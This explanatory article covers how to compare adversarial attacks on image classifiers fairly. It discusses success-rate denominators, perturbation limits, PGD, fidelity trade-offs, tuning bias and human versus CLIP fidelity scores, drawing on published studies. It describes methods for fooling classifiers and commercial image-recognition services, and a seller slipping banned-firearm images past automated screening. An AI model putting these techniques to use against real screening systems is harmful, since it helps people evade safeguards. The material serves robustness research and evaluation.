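# Fair comparison of adversarial attacks at matched success rates

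## Adversarial attacks and what their success rates measure

An adversarial attack alters the input to a machine-learning model so that the model makes a mistake. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers build attacks mainly to find out how easily a model breaks, and they usually rank attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which the attack achieves its stated aim. Much of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. It carries over to language models with small changes. The input is then a prompt, and the aim is often to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

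### One altered photograph

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern, similar to television static, that left the panda looking the same to a person. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. It labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the images.

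Each number in the image moves up or down by 0.007, in whichever direction raises the network's error, although the resulting pattern looks like static. That amount is roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though ε stays the same. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

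*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) defines an adversarial input as one that someone designed to cause a mistake. Most adversarial images also look unchanged to a person, but the definition does not require this, and the paper calls the belief that it does a common misunderstanding.

### Aims and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. With a thousand classes, an untargeted attack has 999 ways to succeed and a targeted attack has one, so their success rates should not be ranked together.

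The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks also changes what counts as an attempt. In *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023) ran targeted attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They tried to push each of 200 digits towards each of the nine wrong classes, which gives 1,800 attempts. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they made one untargeted attempt on each of 1,000 pictures, because trying every class as a target would have been impractical.

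Attacks also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attack can use the target model's outputs and gradients while building the input. The gradient here gives, for each input value, the rate at which the model's error would change if that value rose slightly. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption about an attacker. The purpose of the assumption is to test a model against the worst case. A black-box attack has no access to the model's internals. It may be able to submit inputs and see the model's confidence scores, or only the final label.

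An attacker without white-box access to the target can still run a white-box method on another model, called the surrogate, and then try the resulting inputs on the target. Transfer success is the success rate of such inputs on models the attack did not use, and it tends to be lower than white-box success. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran one attack both ways against a network that classifies the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. The network classified 87.3 percent of unaltered images correctly. The attack cut its accuracy to 50.0 percent when they built the images on the network itself, but only to 64.2 percent when they built them on a separately trained copy.

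### Limits on the change

An attacker who may change anything can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and nobody would call that a flaw in the classifier. Most attacks therefore work under a perturbation limit, a cap on the distance between the altered image and the original. To a computer an image is a long list of numbers, so distance has an exact meaning once one picks a way to measure it. Two measures dominate:

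- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line length: square every change, add the squares and take the root.

The images within distance ε of the original form a ball of radius ε, and the attack has to stay inside it. L-infinity and L2 distance allow quite different changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, shifting all of them by 0.01 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of about 3.9. Switching a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. A small L-infinity ball therefore allows the first change but not the second.

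The radius ε matters as much as the measure. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attack that may move every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which defeats every classifier. We would learn nothing about the attack from a perfect success rate at that radius. Less extreme radii cause problems too, because an attack may do well at one ε and poorly at another, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. Some attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, so their natural result is a distance rather than a success rate.

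Unrestricted attacks drop the distance limit. They may recolour a wall, warp a shape or redraw a texture, which changes many pixel values by a large amount while a person still sees the same object. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) defines these examples as any image the model labels incorrectly, which makes examples under a perturbation limit a special case. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires that the altered image keep the label people would give the original, that the model get it wrong, and that human raters find it no more modified-looking than real images, within a stated tolerance. In its test with 346 participants, none of six published attacks produced images that passed as unmodified.

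### Projected gradient descent

The attack in the CIFAR-10 experiment was projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard white-box attack under a perturbation limit. In its L-infinity form it works like this:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's error with respect to the image.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the error.
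4. If any number has left the ball, move it back to the edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

One round is x′ = Π[x + α·sign(∇L)], where L is the error, ∇L its gradient and Π the projection. For L2 limits, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. The attack hyperparameters are the settings chosen before the attack runs, here the step size α and the number of steps. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 inside an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3. The same attack would look weaker if its steps were too small to reach the edge of the ball, so tuning alone can change a success rate.

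The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to alter the panda, is PGD reduced to a single step of size ε from the original image. It is deterministic, so the same image and model always give the same output. The basic iterative method is also deterministic, because it takes repeated steps but starts from the original image. PGD is random because of its first step, which *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes as adding uniform noise between −ε and +ε to every number in the image.

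Other attacks are random throughout. The Square attack, one of twenty black-box attacks surveyed in *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), places coloured squares at random positions and keeps those that increase the model's error. Zhang and colleagues draw the whole altered image from a probability distribution. By contrast, the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) is deterministic unless the user switches on random restarts, which run it again from new starting points near the original image.

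A deterministic attack gives the same result each time it runs on a given input, but a random attack may succeed on a second run after failing on the first, so its success rate depends on how many tries it gets. In the MNIST experiment, PGD with one start per image left the network 93.2 percent accurate, and twenty starts lowered that to 90.4 percent. The gain was modest for twenty times as many gradient calculations because PGD ends at very similar levels of error almost regardless of where it begins, as Mądry and colleagues found over as many as 100,000 restarts on a single image. Extra tries do not always change which model looks more vulnerable, either. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD with three starts per input on two families of vision models, and all the success rates rose, but the same family remained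 more vulnerable. An attack that draws very different candidates each time can gain far more from repetition, so a fair account has to state the attack budget, meaning the model calls, gradient calls, samples or computing time allowed per input.

### Counting successes

Written out, the attack success rate is a simple fraction:

attack success rate = inputs on which the attack achieves its aim ÷ inputs attempted

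Success rates are difficult to compare because papers use different denominators. Cinà and colleagues divide by every input in the dataset, while Mahmood and Rathbun divide only by the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The second convention excludes successes that require no attack. As Fazlija and colleagues note, if the model already classifies a picture of a cat as a dog, an attacker could leave the picture unchanged and count it as a success.

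The CIFAR-10 network shows how much the two conventions can differ. Its accuracy was 87.3 percent on clean images and 45.8 percent under a stronger, 20-step version of PGD. The model was therefore wrong on 54.2 percent of all images under attack, which could be reported as the success rate. But it had already misclassified 12.7 percent of the images before the attack. If those images stayed wrong, the attack broke 41.5 of the 87.3 percent that were originally right, a success rate of 47.5 percent. The gap widens as clean accuracy falls, so a table that mixes the two conventions favours whichever attack was tested on the less accurate model. Papers also differ in what they count as a success, which affects the numerator.

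Even once the fraction is defined, the success rate depends on both the attack and the model. When Mądry and colleagues limited PGD by L2 distance instead of L-infinity distance, it failed to find adversarial examples for their MNIST network even at a large radius. A different attack, which uses no gradients, then showed that the network was much more brittle than PGD's result suggested. The likely explanation is that the network's first layer had learned to threshold pixel values, which hid the gradient that PGD needs.

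### Success against fidelity

A success rate also doesn't show how much the attack changed the image. Fidelity is how well an altered input keeps the meaning or appearance of the original, according to a stated measure such as a distance, a similarity score from software, or the judgement of human raters. A perturbation limit caps the distance from the original, which guarantees a minimum fidelity by that measure. Unrestricted attacks have no such minimum, so evaluators must measure fidelity separately. Most attacks can raise their success rate by sacrificing some fidelity.

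A hypothetical attack has one hyperparameter, the weight it puts on fooling the model. Fidelity here is the share of altered images that people still label correctly.

| Weight on fooling the model | Attack success rate | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% |
| 5 | 70% | 90% |
| 20 | 95% | 65% |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of success and fidelity that the attack reaches at one setting of the weight. The operating points for all possible weights make up the trade-off curve.

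Real attacks behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran their ImageNet attack at weights of 5, 10 and 20, and white-box success rose from 84.5 to 88.4 to 91.3 percent. They also showed people each original next to its altered copy and asked which one a computer had modified. People wrongly picked the original 31.2, 28.3 and 25.4 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean that they could not tell the two apart. Raising the weight made the same attack more successful but easier to spot.

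Suppose that a rival to the invented attack reports 80 percent success. By that number alone, it looks twice as good as the first row and clearly worse than the third. If its fidelity is 88 percent, it probably beats the invented attack, whose curve should pass near 80 percent fidelity at that level of success. If its fidelity is 60 percent, it is worse than the third row in both success and fidelity. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show which attack is better. Attacks without a perturbation limit also have no shared ε at which to compare them, which is why *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls a fair comparison of their strength challenging.

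## Tuning each attack to the same target rate

A researcher can still compare two attacks that share no ε by running a matched comparison, in which she tunes both attacks until they match on another measure. She might adjust each attack until it succeeds on 90 percent of the images, then check which one left the images closer to the originals.

Every attack has some setting c that the researcher can vary, such as ε or the weight on fooling the model. At each value of c, the attack reaches a value q(c) on one quantity and r(c) on another. To compare attacks A and B, she has to:

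1. Choose the quantity q and a target value q*.
2. Find a setting c_A at which q_A(c_A) = q*, and a setting c_B at which q_B(c_B) = q*.
3. Rank the two attacks by r_A(c_A) and r_B(c_B).

The settings need not be equal across attacks, because a weight of 20 in one attack is not comparable to a weight of 20 in another. Success, fidelity or the perturbation limit can serve as q, and choosing the perturbation limit makes the second step trivial. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) follows the common practice of matching the perturbation limit, with an L-infinity limit of 16/255 for every attack and a set of 1,000 images.

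### The case for matching

Without matched success rates, an attack can succeed more often by damaging the input more. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that one attack may transfer better than another only because it changes the image more. Its higher success rate would then not measure how well it chooses its changes.

The size of the change to an image can have a large effect on an attack's success rate. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) built adversarial images with nine attacks on their own surrogate models and sent them to image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. The L2 size of the change had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the rate of misclassification. They also tested a very simple attack that moves every number in the image up or down by 0.1 at random, redrawing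 the pattern up to 1,000 times until one fools the surrogate. Its images fooled Google's service 39.1 percent of the time, Baidu's 36.7 percent, Alibaba's 25.4 percent and Amazon's 16.5 percent. Many of the nine attacks did worse under the same L-infinity limit.

Random noise would therefore rank above several published algorithms if success were the only criterion. The shared L-infinity limit didn't prevent this, because the noise changes every input value by the full amount allowed, while some of the other attacks change them by much less. Matching removes the advantage of doing more damage only if q measures the damage that matters.

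The choice of q can reverse a result. At the usual limit of ε = 16/255, attacks with higher transfer success tend to leave more visible damage, such as coloured speckles and rings around edges. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied ε from 2/255 to 32/255 to compare the attacks at equal success. At equal success, the stronger attacks had better image quality on almost every metric. A stronger attack needs a smaller ε to reach the same success, and the smaller ε more than makes up for its rougher pattern.

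Dai and colleagues' main success rate averages results on the surrogate and seven other models, so attacks with equal rates can still differ in transfer success. For example, an attack that always fools the surrogate and one that fools it only 80 percent of the time can both average 50 percent, but the first has a success rate of 42.9 percent on the other seven models and the second 45.7 percent.

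### The winner can depend on the target

Call the invented attack from the previous section A, and suppose a researcher tunes a second invented attack, B, to the same three success rates:

| Target success rate | Fidelity of A | Fidelity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 90% |
| 70% | 90% | 86% |
| 95% | 65% | 78% |

A's fidelity is 4 points higher than B's at a target of 70 percent, but 13 points lower at a target of 95 percent. If we draw straight lines between the rows, the two trade-off curves cross at about 76 percent success and 84 percent fidelity.

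Both results are correct. A is better for someone who can accept many failures but needs the images to look right, and B is better for someone who needs nearly every image to work. A paper that reports only one target rate shouldn't draw a conclusion about the attacks in general. A researcher who sees both curves before setting the target can choose one that makes either attack come out ahead.

Matching the attacks on fidelity and comparing their success rates doesn't help, because which attack does better still depends on the level chosen. At 90 percent fidelity, A succeeds 70 percent of the time and B only 40 percent. At 80 percent fidelity, A succeeds 80 percent of the time and B about 89 percent.

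### When no matching is needed

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good in both success rate and fidelity, and strictly better in at least one. When one attack's operating point dominates another's, we can compare them without choosing a target rate or deciding how much fidelity is worth.

The ImageNet experiment of Zhang and colleagues has examples of dominance and a case where it fails. They compared their attack at three weights c with four other unrestricted attacks (NCF, cAdv, ACE and ColorFool) at one setting each. All used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The human score is again how often people wrongly picked the original, so a higher score means a less noticeable attack. Transfer success is the average over eight other models, three of which have defences against adversarial examples.

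| Attack | Human score | Transfer success | White-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2.6% | 66.2% | 94.2% |
| cAdv | 16.9% | 55.2% | 93.3% |
| ACE | 11.2% | 49.9% | 91.2% |
| ColorFool | 6.7% | 50.3% | 90.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, c = 5 | 31.2% | 51.6% | 84.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, c = 10 | 28.3% | 55.9% | 88.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, c = 20 | 25.4% | 59.6% | 91.3% |

At c = 20, the new attack beats cAdv, ACE and ColorFool on both the human score and transfer success. It leads cAdv, the closest of the three, by 8.5 points on the human score and 4.4 points on transfer success. It also has a higher success rate than all three on each of the eight models, so it leads on transfer success however one averages the models.

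The other two weights give weaker results against cAdv. At c = 10 the new attack still dominates on the averages, but its lead in transfer success is only 0.7 points. It is ahead on four of the five undefended models and behind on the fifth and on all three defended ones. At c = 5 its transfer success is lower than cAdv's, so neither point dominates the other, and reporting only this weight would have left the comparison undecided.

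Whether one attack dominates another also depends on which success rate is used. On white-box success, cAdv is 2 points ahead of the new attack at c = 20, and the new attack's lead over ACE shrinks to one image in 1,000. The new attack has a clear advantage only on transfer success.

NCF has 6.6 points more transfer success than the new attack at c = 20, but its human score is 22.8 points lower. The new attack is better if a point of human score is worth more than 0.29 points of transfer success, and otherwise NCF is better. How much a point of human score is worth depends on the attacker's goal, so it can't be read from the table. Someone who wants to get altered pictures past human moderators would care a great deal about the human score, while someone who attacks a fully automatic system might not care at all.

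One more run might have allowed a matched comparison with NCF. Raising c from 10 to 20 increased the new attack's transfer success by 3.7 points and lowered its human score by 2.9 points. If that trade-off continued, the attack would reach NCF's transfer success of 66.2 percent with a human score of about 20 percent, far above NCF's 2.6 percent. But the gains in transfer success were already shrinking, from 4.3 points when c doubled from 5 to 10, so the attack may never reach 66.2 percent at any weight.

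The table also compares individual settings rather than whole methods. cAdv has only one row, and a gentler version might have a higher human score and lower transfer success. If cAdv follows an ordinary trade-off curve, retuning could raise its human score (16.9 percent) or its transfer success (55.2 percent) only by lowering the other, so no retuned version could dominate the new attack at c = 20. But the new attack might not dominate every retuned version either. And if the published setting was a poor one, better tuning could improve both numbers.

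### Missing the target

Attacks rarely hit a target exactly. Calibration error is the gap between the target and the value of q that the attack reaches. It matters because r changes with q, so an attack that misses in the right direction gets a better r, which is used to rank the attacks.

On ImageNet, raising c from 5 to 20 gained the attack 8.0 points of transfer success and lost it 5.8 points of human score, or about 1.4 points of success for each point of human score. If two runs of this attack both aim for a human score of 28 percent, but one lands on 26 and the other on 30, then at that rate the more noticeable run would have about 5.5 points more transfer success, which is more than the 4.4 points by which the attack at c = 20 leads cAdv.

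Mismatches of this size do occur. In their MNIST experiment, Zhang and colleagues tuned four attacks to about 90 percent on a human test and got between 88.4 and 92.6 percent.

The slope of 1.4 is only an estimate. If people judged each of the 1,000 pairs once, the 5.8-point drop in human score has a standard error of about 2 points. Within one standard error of that drop, the slope ranges from 1.0 to 2.1, even if we ignore the error in the success rates.

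Interpolation removes most of the calibration error. A human score of exactly 30 percent lies 41 percent of the way from the result at c = 5 to the result at c = 10, which gives an estimated transfer success of 53.4 percent. Interpolating to match cAdv's transfer success of 55.2 percent gives the new attack a human score of about 28.8 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for cAdv.

Some attacks have no setting that reaches the target. Petrov and Hospedales ran five attacks on one image and recorded the mean squared error from the original when each attack first fooled the model. DeepFool needed an error of about 0.000008. An attack that only lowers the contrast needed 0.095, roughly 12,000 times as much, so no single distance threshold is very informative about both.

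Their solution was to let each attack run freely and then clip the finished image so that no pixel differed from the original by more than a fixed amount. This sets the same limit for every attack but affects them differently. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same amount, so clipping its output to a smaller radius gives almost the same image as running it at that radius. The Carlini–Wagner attack, another of the three in their main experiment, minimises L2 distance and spreads its changes unevenly. Clipping cuts off its largest changes, which may be the ones that matter most. If the attack had run under the limit from the start, it could have compensated by changing other pixels more.

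### Sampling error

An attack that hits the target exactly on the test images may still miss it on other images. For a true success rate p and n independent images, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). If an attack fools exactly 900 of 1,000 images, the estimated standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 88.1 to 91.9 percent. Narrowing that interval to half a point either way would take almost 14,000 images.

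If two attacks with this success rate each run on a separate set of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between their measured rates is 1.3 points. The error is usually smaller when both attacks run on the same images, because they often fail on the same ones. This is a good reason to use the same images for every attack.

### Targets near 0 or 100 percent

A target success rate near 0 or 100 percent makes differences between attacks hard to detect. Suppose attack B has 1.5 times the odds of success of attack A. If A succeeds 50 percent of the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so B's odds are 1.5 to 1, a success rate of 60 percent. If each attack is tested on its own set of 1,000 images, that is a difference of 100 successes, or about 4.5 standard errors. But if A succeeds 99 percent of the time, the same advantage raises B's rate only to 99.3 percent. The difference is then about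 3 successes, which is less than one standard error.

For this reason, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, chose a separate L-infinity limit for each model so that the best attack would leave it roughly 50 percent accurate. One of their models was an ImageNet network trained with a defence called logit pairing. In the untargeted test, at ε = 0.0015, PGD left this network 53.3 percent accurate and their new attack left it 42.5 percent accurate, a clear gap. In the targeted test, they used ε = 0.04, which was too large to meet the 50 percent target. PGD left the network 1.5 percent accurate, a variant of PGD left it 0.6 percent accurate and the new attack left it 0.9 percent accurate. This was the only one of their twelve L-infinity tests that the new attack did not win, but it lost to the variant by three images out of 1,000, which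 is almost no evidence about which attack is stronger.

The other eleven tests were more informative, although the best attack left between 31.2 and 69.5 percent accuracy when the target was roughly 50. These misses mattered less than they would in other designs because all the attacks in a test had the same ε, so the target only affected the accuracy level at which they were compared.

The same problem appears at low success rates, when a defence works well. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on graph neural networks, which classify the items in a network from the links between them. The attacks could add or remove one link. On the dataset Citeseer, they made an undefended model misclassify between 15.2 and 34.5 percent of the chosen items. A crude baseline that uses neither gradients nor a surrogate came last. Against a defended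 model, all the rates fell to between 3.1 and 4.7 percent, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points, and the crude baseline tied for first place. These rates were too low to distinguish the attacks, so the tie doesn't show that the baseline had caught up with the others.

### Settings chosen on the test images

Tuning introduces a further error if the researcher chooses settings on the same images that she uses for the final result. Each setting's measured success rate depends partly on luck, and the setting with the highest measured rate is likely to have been lucky. If ten settings all have a true success rate of 90 percent and their errors on 1,000 images are independent, the highest of the ten measured rates will be about 91.5 percent on average. In practice, the settings are tested on the same images, so their errors are partly shared, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

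In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2025) took care to avoid this. They tuned FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, on CIFAR-10 images separate from their 1,000 test images. For each of nine models, they tuned twelve versions of the attack, ranked them on the tuning images and ran the top three on the test images. They compared the results for each model with the better of two versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

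With its default settings, FMN lost to Auto-PGD on all nine models. After tuning, Mura and colleagues report that it won on seven. But that count uses whichever of the three tuned versions did best on the test images. The version that ranked first on the tuning images won on only four models, tied on one and lost on four. The three extra wins were by one, four and four images out of 1,000. Mura and colleagues also picked the better of Auto-PGD's two versions on the test images, which gave it a similar advantage. Tuning clearly helped FMN, but whether the tuned attack beats Auto-PGD is much less certain than seven wins out of nine suggests.

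In a matched comparison, tuning on the test images also hides the calibration error, because the researcher adjusts c until the measured rate is 90.0 percent and the table then shows a perfect match. If she tunes on one set of images and reports both q and r on another, readers can see by how much each attack missed the target rate. Similarly, Ngo and colleagues choose the settings for each model in their benchmark on validation data, measure the attacks on separate test data, and repeat the whole procedure on five random splits. They write that researchers in their field often mix the two stages.

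### Unequal effort and single settings

Even with separate images, one attack may get more tuning than another. In the FMN experiment, the top-ranked tuned version lowered the nine models' average accuracy by 2.7 points more than the default version did. If a new attack were compared with FMN at its default settings, much of any lead might come from FMN's lack of tuning. Ngo and colleagues find that researchers often test new graph attacks under more favourable conditions than the older attacks used for comparison.

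Tuning is slow, which helps to explain the imbalance. One FMN run on 128 images took about 7.5 seconds, while tuning a single version of the attack took about 263 seconds. Petrov and Hospedales searched for settings by hand because a systematic search would have been too slow. Brendel and colleagues made a larger effort to tune the attacks they wanted to beat, trying up to 96 settings for the Carlini–Wagner attack but only one for SparseFool. But the number of settings is a poor measure of effort, because some attacks have much less to tune than others.

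Finally, a result at one setting can be mistaken for a result about the whole method. Petrov and Hospedales call this "parameter overfitting", and the study of commercial services by Mao and colleagues is a good example. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a setting κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead before the attack counts as successful on the surrogate. Mao and colleagues set κ to 0, which they considered fair because the other attacks have no equivalent setting. At κ = 0, the attack's misclassification rate on photographs of objects was about 12 points lower than the fast gradient sign method's.

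They warn that their conclusions about the attacks hold only for the settings they chose, and that a real attacker might prefer a larger κ. But a larger κ may not help. When they raised it from 60 to 200 on one surrogate in a separate test, the attack produced about a quarter fewer adversarial images, and those images were no better at fooling Amazon's service. So it is unclear how much of the 12-point gap would remain if both attacks used their best settings.

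## Matching attacks on how well the image is preserved

Matching unrestricted attacks on fidelity requires a measure of damage, and pixel distance is a poor one. Shifting a handwritten digit one pixel to the left leaves it perfectly legible, but some pixels at the edges of its strokes change from black to nearly white. That is an L-infinity distance close to 1, far beyond PGD's limit of 0.3 on MNIST. Zhang and colleagues point out that a distance limit is already an assumption about which images keep the original's meaning. Penalising squared L2 distance, for example, assumes that these images follow a Gaussian distribution centred on the original. Their attack replaces the Gaussian with a generative model that learns from examples which changes preserve meaning. For MNIST, they trained it on shifted, rotated and bent copies of each digit.

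The choice of fidelity measure determines which changes to the final image count as damage. An attack that changes colours scores badly if the measure is sensitive to colour, as does one that moves things if the measure is sensitive to position. The same attack can therefore rank first on one measure and last on another.

### Three questions for annotators

In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiment, five annotators had ten seconds per image to say which digit they saw. An answer counted in the attack's favour if it matched the original digit. This test is lenient because it doesn't penalise smudging, bending or shadowing a digit, however obvious, as long as people can still read it.

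For ImageNet, they used the pair test described earlier, in which people pick the altered image, again with ten seconds per judgement. Suppose an annotator spots the change in a share d of the pairs and guesses in the rest. The share of wrong answers is then (1 − d)/2, or 50 percent if nobody can see the changes. On that assumption, people spotted the change in about 38 percent of pairs for the best score in the experiment, 31.2 percent, and in about 95 percent of pairs for NCF's score of 2.6 percent.

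The pair test is strict about visible editing but doesn't check whether the image's meaning has changed. An attack that replaced a photograph of a hamster with a real photograph of a horse would score about 50 percent, because neither picture would show signs of editing.

*Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that starts from a concept, such as one particular long-eared corgi, and generates a new picture of it instead of editing an existing one. The paper measures preservation by showing five annotators two images at a time and asking whether both show the "same item". The score is the share of adversarial images judged to show the same item. Each attack produced 780 images, one for every combination of 26 objects and 30 target classes.

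| Test | Changes that cost the attack nothing | Changes that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Shifts, bends, smudges, obvious tampering | Anything that makes people read another digit |
| Pick the altered image | Anything that looks like an ordinary photograph, even of another object | Visible signs of editing |
| Same item | New pose, viewpoint, background or accessories | A badly distorted shape, or a colour change that affects recognition |

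A score of 90 percent on one of these tests has no equivalent on the others, so a matched comparison has to use the same test for every attack.

### CLIP and the annotators disagree

Human tests are slow and expensive, so many papers also report an automatic score. A common choice is CLIP, a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a long list of numbers. Training on captioned pictures pulls the list for a picture towards the list for its own caption. As Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, explain, one can compare two pictures by taking the cosine of the angle between their lists:

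similarity = φ(x₁)·φ(x₂) ÷ (‖φ(x₁)‖ ‖φ(x₂)‖)

Here φ(x) is the list for image x, and a similarity of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction.

The concept-based paper reports both the CLIP score and the same-item score. ProbAttack in the table is the earlier ImageNet method of Zhang and colleagues, which works from a single photograph. DiffAttack and ACA alter an image through the internal representation of an image generator. The new attack has two variants, which differ in how they choose among candidate images that tie on how highly the classifier ranks the target class. The conservative variant takes the candidate with the lowest probability for that class, and the aggressive variant takes the one with the highest.

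| Attack | CLIP similarity | Same-item score |
|---|---|---|
| NCF | 0.8728 | 0.1859 |
| ProbAttack | 0.8581 | 0.8041 |
| Concept-based, conservative | 0.8283 | 0.9654 |
| DiffAttack | 0.8093 | 0.7577 |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 0.8043 | 0.8808 |
| ACA | 0.7861 | 0.2808 |

NCF has the highest CLIP similarity but the lowest score from the annotators. Zhang and colleagues write that both of their variants outperform the other methods on their similarity and quality measures. That is true of the same-item score and seven automatic image-quality scores, but on CLIP the conservative variant is third and the aggressive one fifth. When they repeated the automatic measurements with four surrogates other than ResNet-50, NCF had the highest CLIP score every time. They ran the human test only for ResNet-50 because of its cost.

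The likely explanation is that CLIP similarity falls when the scene changes, even if the object does not. NCF changes only the colours, so a caption for the original would usually still fit, while a new picture of the corgi on a beach needs a different caption. ProbAttack is a useful check because the concept-based attack uses the same method with 30 pictures of the object instead of one. Moving from ProbAttack to the conservative variant lowers CLIP similarity by 0.03 and raises the same-item score by 0.16, as we would expect if changes of pose and background that the annotators ignore lower CLIP similarity.

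Majority voting may have exaggerated the gap in the human scores. Zhang and colleagues do not state how they combined the five votes, but they probably took the majority, because five of the six scores correspond to a whole number of images out of 780 (NCF's to 145), as they would if each image received one verdict. Majority voting widens gaps. If each annotator independently has a 70 percent chance of accepting an image from one attack and a 30 percent chance for another, the majority will accept about 84 and 16 percent. The order of the attacks stays the same, though, and NCF's deficit is far too large to be explained by majority voting alone.

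### The colour rule

NCF divides a picture into segments, such as sky, wall and dog, and recolours each one in colours that are realistic for that kind of thing. Annotators had to answer "No" if there was a "clear and noticeable color difference that affects recognizing the item". This rule penalises the colour changes that NCF makes, so it must account for some of NCF's low score.

The rule is defensible for the colourful sneaker, one of the 26 objects, because it would be a different shoe in other colours. The rule is harder to defend for a dog, since most people would accept that a badly tinted photograph still shows the same animal. The last clause of the rule leaves this to the annotator, and five people may not all have read it the same way.

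NCF also came last in two studies that did not use the colour rule. One was the pair test. In the other, by Fazlija and colleagues, each participant saw 50 real and 50 altered images one at a time and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). NCF's images averaged −1.69, the lowest of six attacks. The highest average was −0.52, for AdvPP, another name for the ImageNet method of Zhang and colleagues. So the colour rule is unlikely to be the only reason people reject NCF's images. But participants in both studies judged whether a picture looked edited, and an obviously edited picture can still show the same item. Repeating the same-item test without the colour rule would show how much of NCF's low score the rule explains.

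### The case for new poses and backgrounds

The instructions set strict requirements for colour but none for pose, viewpoint or background. Zhang and colleagues leave these free for two reasons, the first of which is technical. Few images are both very close to one photograph of a corgi and likely to be classified as, say, an ambulance, so an attack that has to stay near one photograph tends either to fail or to distort the dog. Pictures of the same dog in many poses and places vary much more, so more of them will fool the classifier while still showing the dog properly.

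The second reason is practical. They describe a seller who advertises a banned item, such as a particular model of firearm, on a platform that screens pictures automatically. Buyers must be able to recognise the exact model, but the seller doesn't care about the background. For this attacker, the same-item test is the right measure of how well the image is preserved, and CLIP similarity is not.

Other attackers have to alter a specific existing picture, such as a medical scan already on file. A new picture of the same patient would be useless to them, so CLIP's penalty for changing the scene would be reasonable.

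The four rival attacks all work from a single image, but the concept-based attack doesn't have that restriction, and the same-item test doesn't adjust for the difference. The concept-based attack's score of 0.9654 is good evidence that it keeps the object recognisable, but doesn't show that it preserves a given photograph better than ProbAttack does. A high success rate doesn't explain NCF's low score, because NCF reached the target class on only about 1 percent of attempts in this experiment.

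Human studies can also rank the same two attacks in opposite orders, so a researcher can find one that favors either attack. On the same-item test, DiffAttack scored 0.76 and ACA only 0.28. In the study by Fazlija and colleagues, participants rated ACA's images as more real than DiffAttack's, with averages of −1.16 and −1.39. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. This would explain both results, because such images can look relatively natural but often show a different item. However, the two studies used different target models and images, so their results are not strictly comparable.

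### How well automatic scores agree with people

NCF also scores well on automatic measures other than CLIP. Fazlija and colleagues ranked their six attacks on eight automatic measures of image quality and similarity and added up the ranks. NCF came first with 31 points although people rated it worst, while AdvPP, which people rated best, came fifth with 17.

The human ratings cover only images that fooled the model, and AdvPP succeeded on 8.1 percent of images while NCF succeeded on 92.2 percent. The ratings therefore don't show which attack would look better at the same success rate. But people rated and software scored the same attacks at the same settings, so their disagreement doesn't come from differences in attacks or settings.

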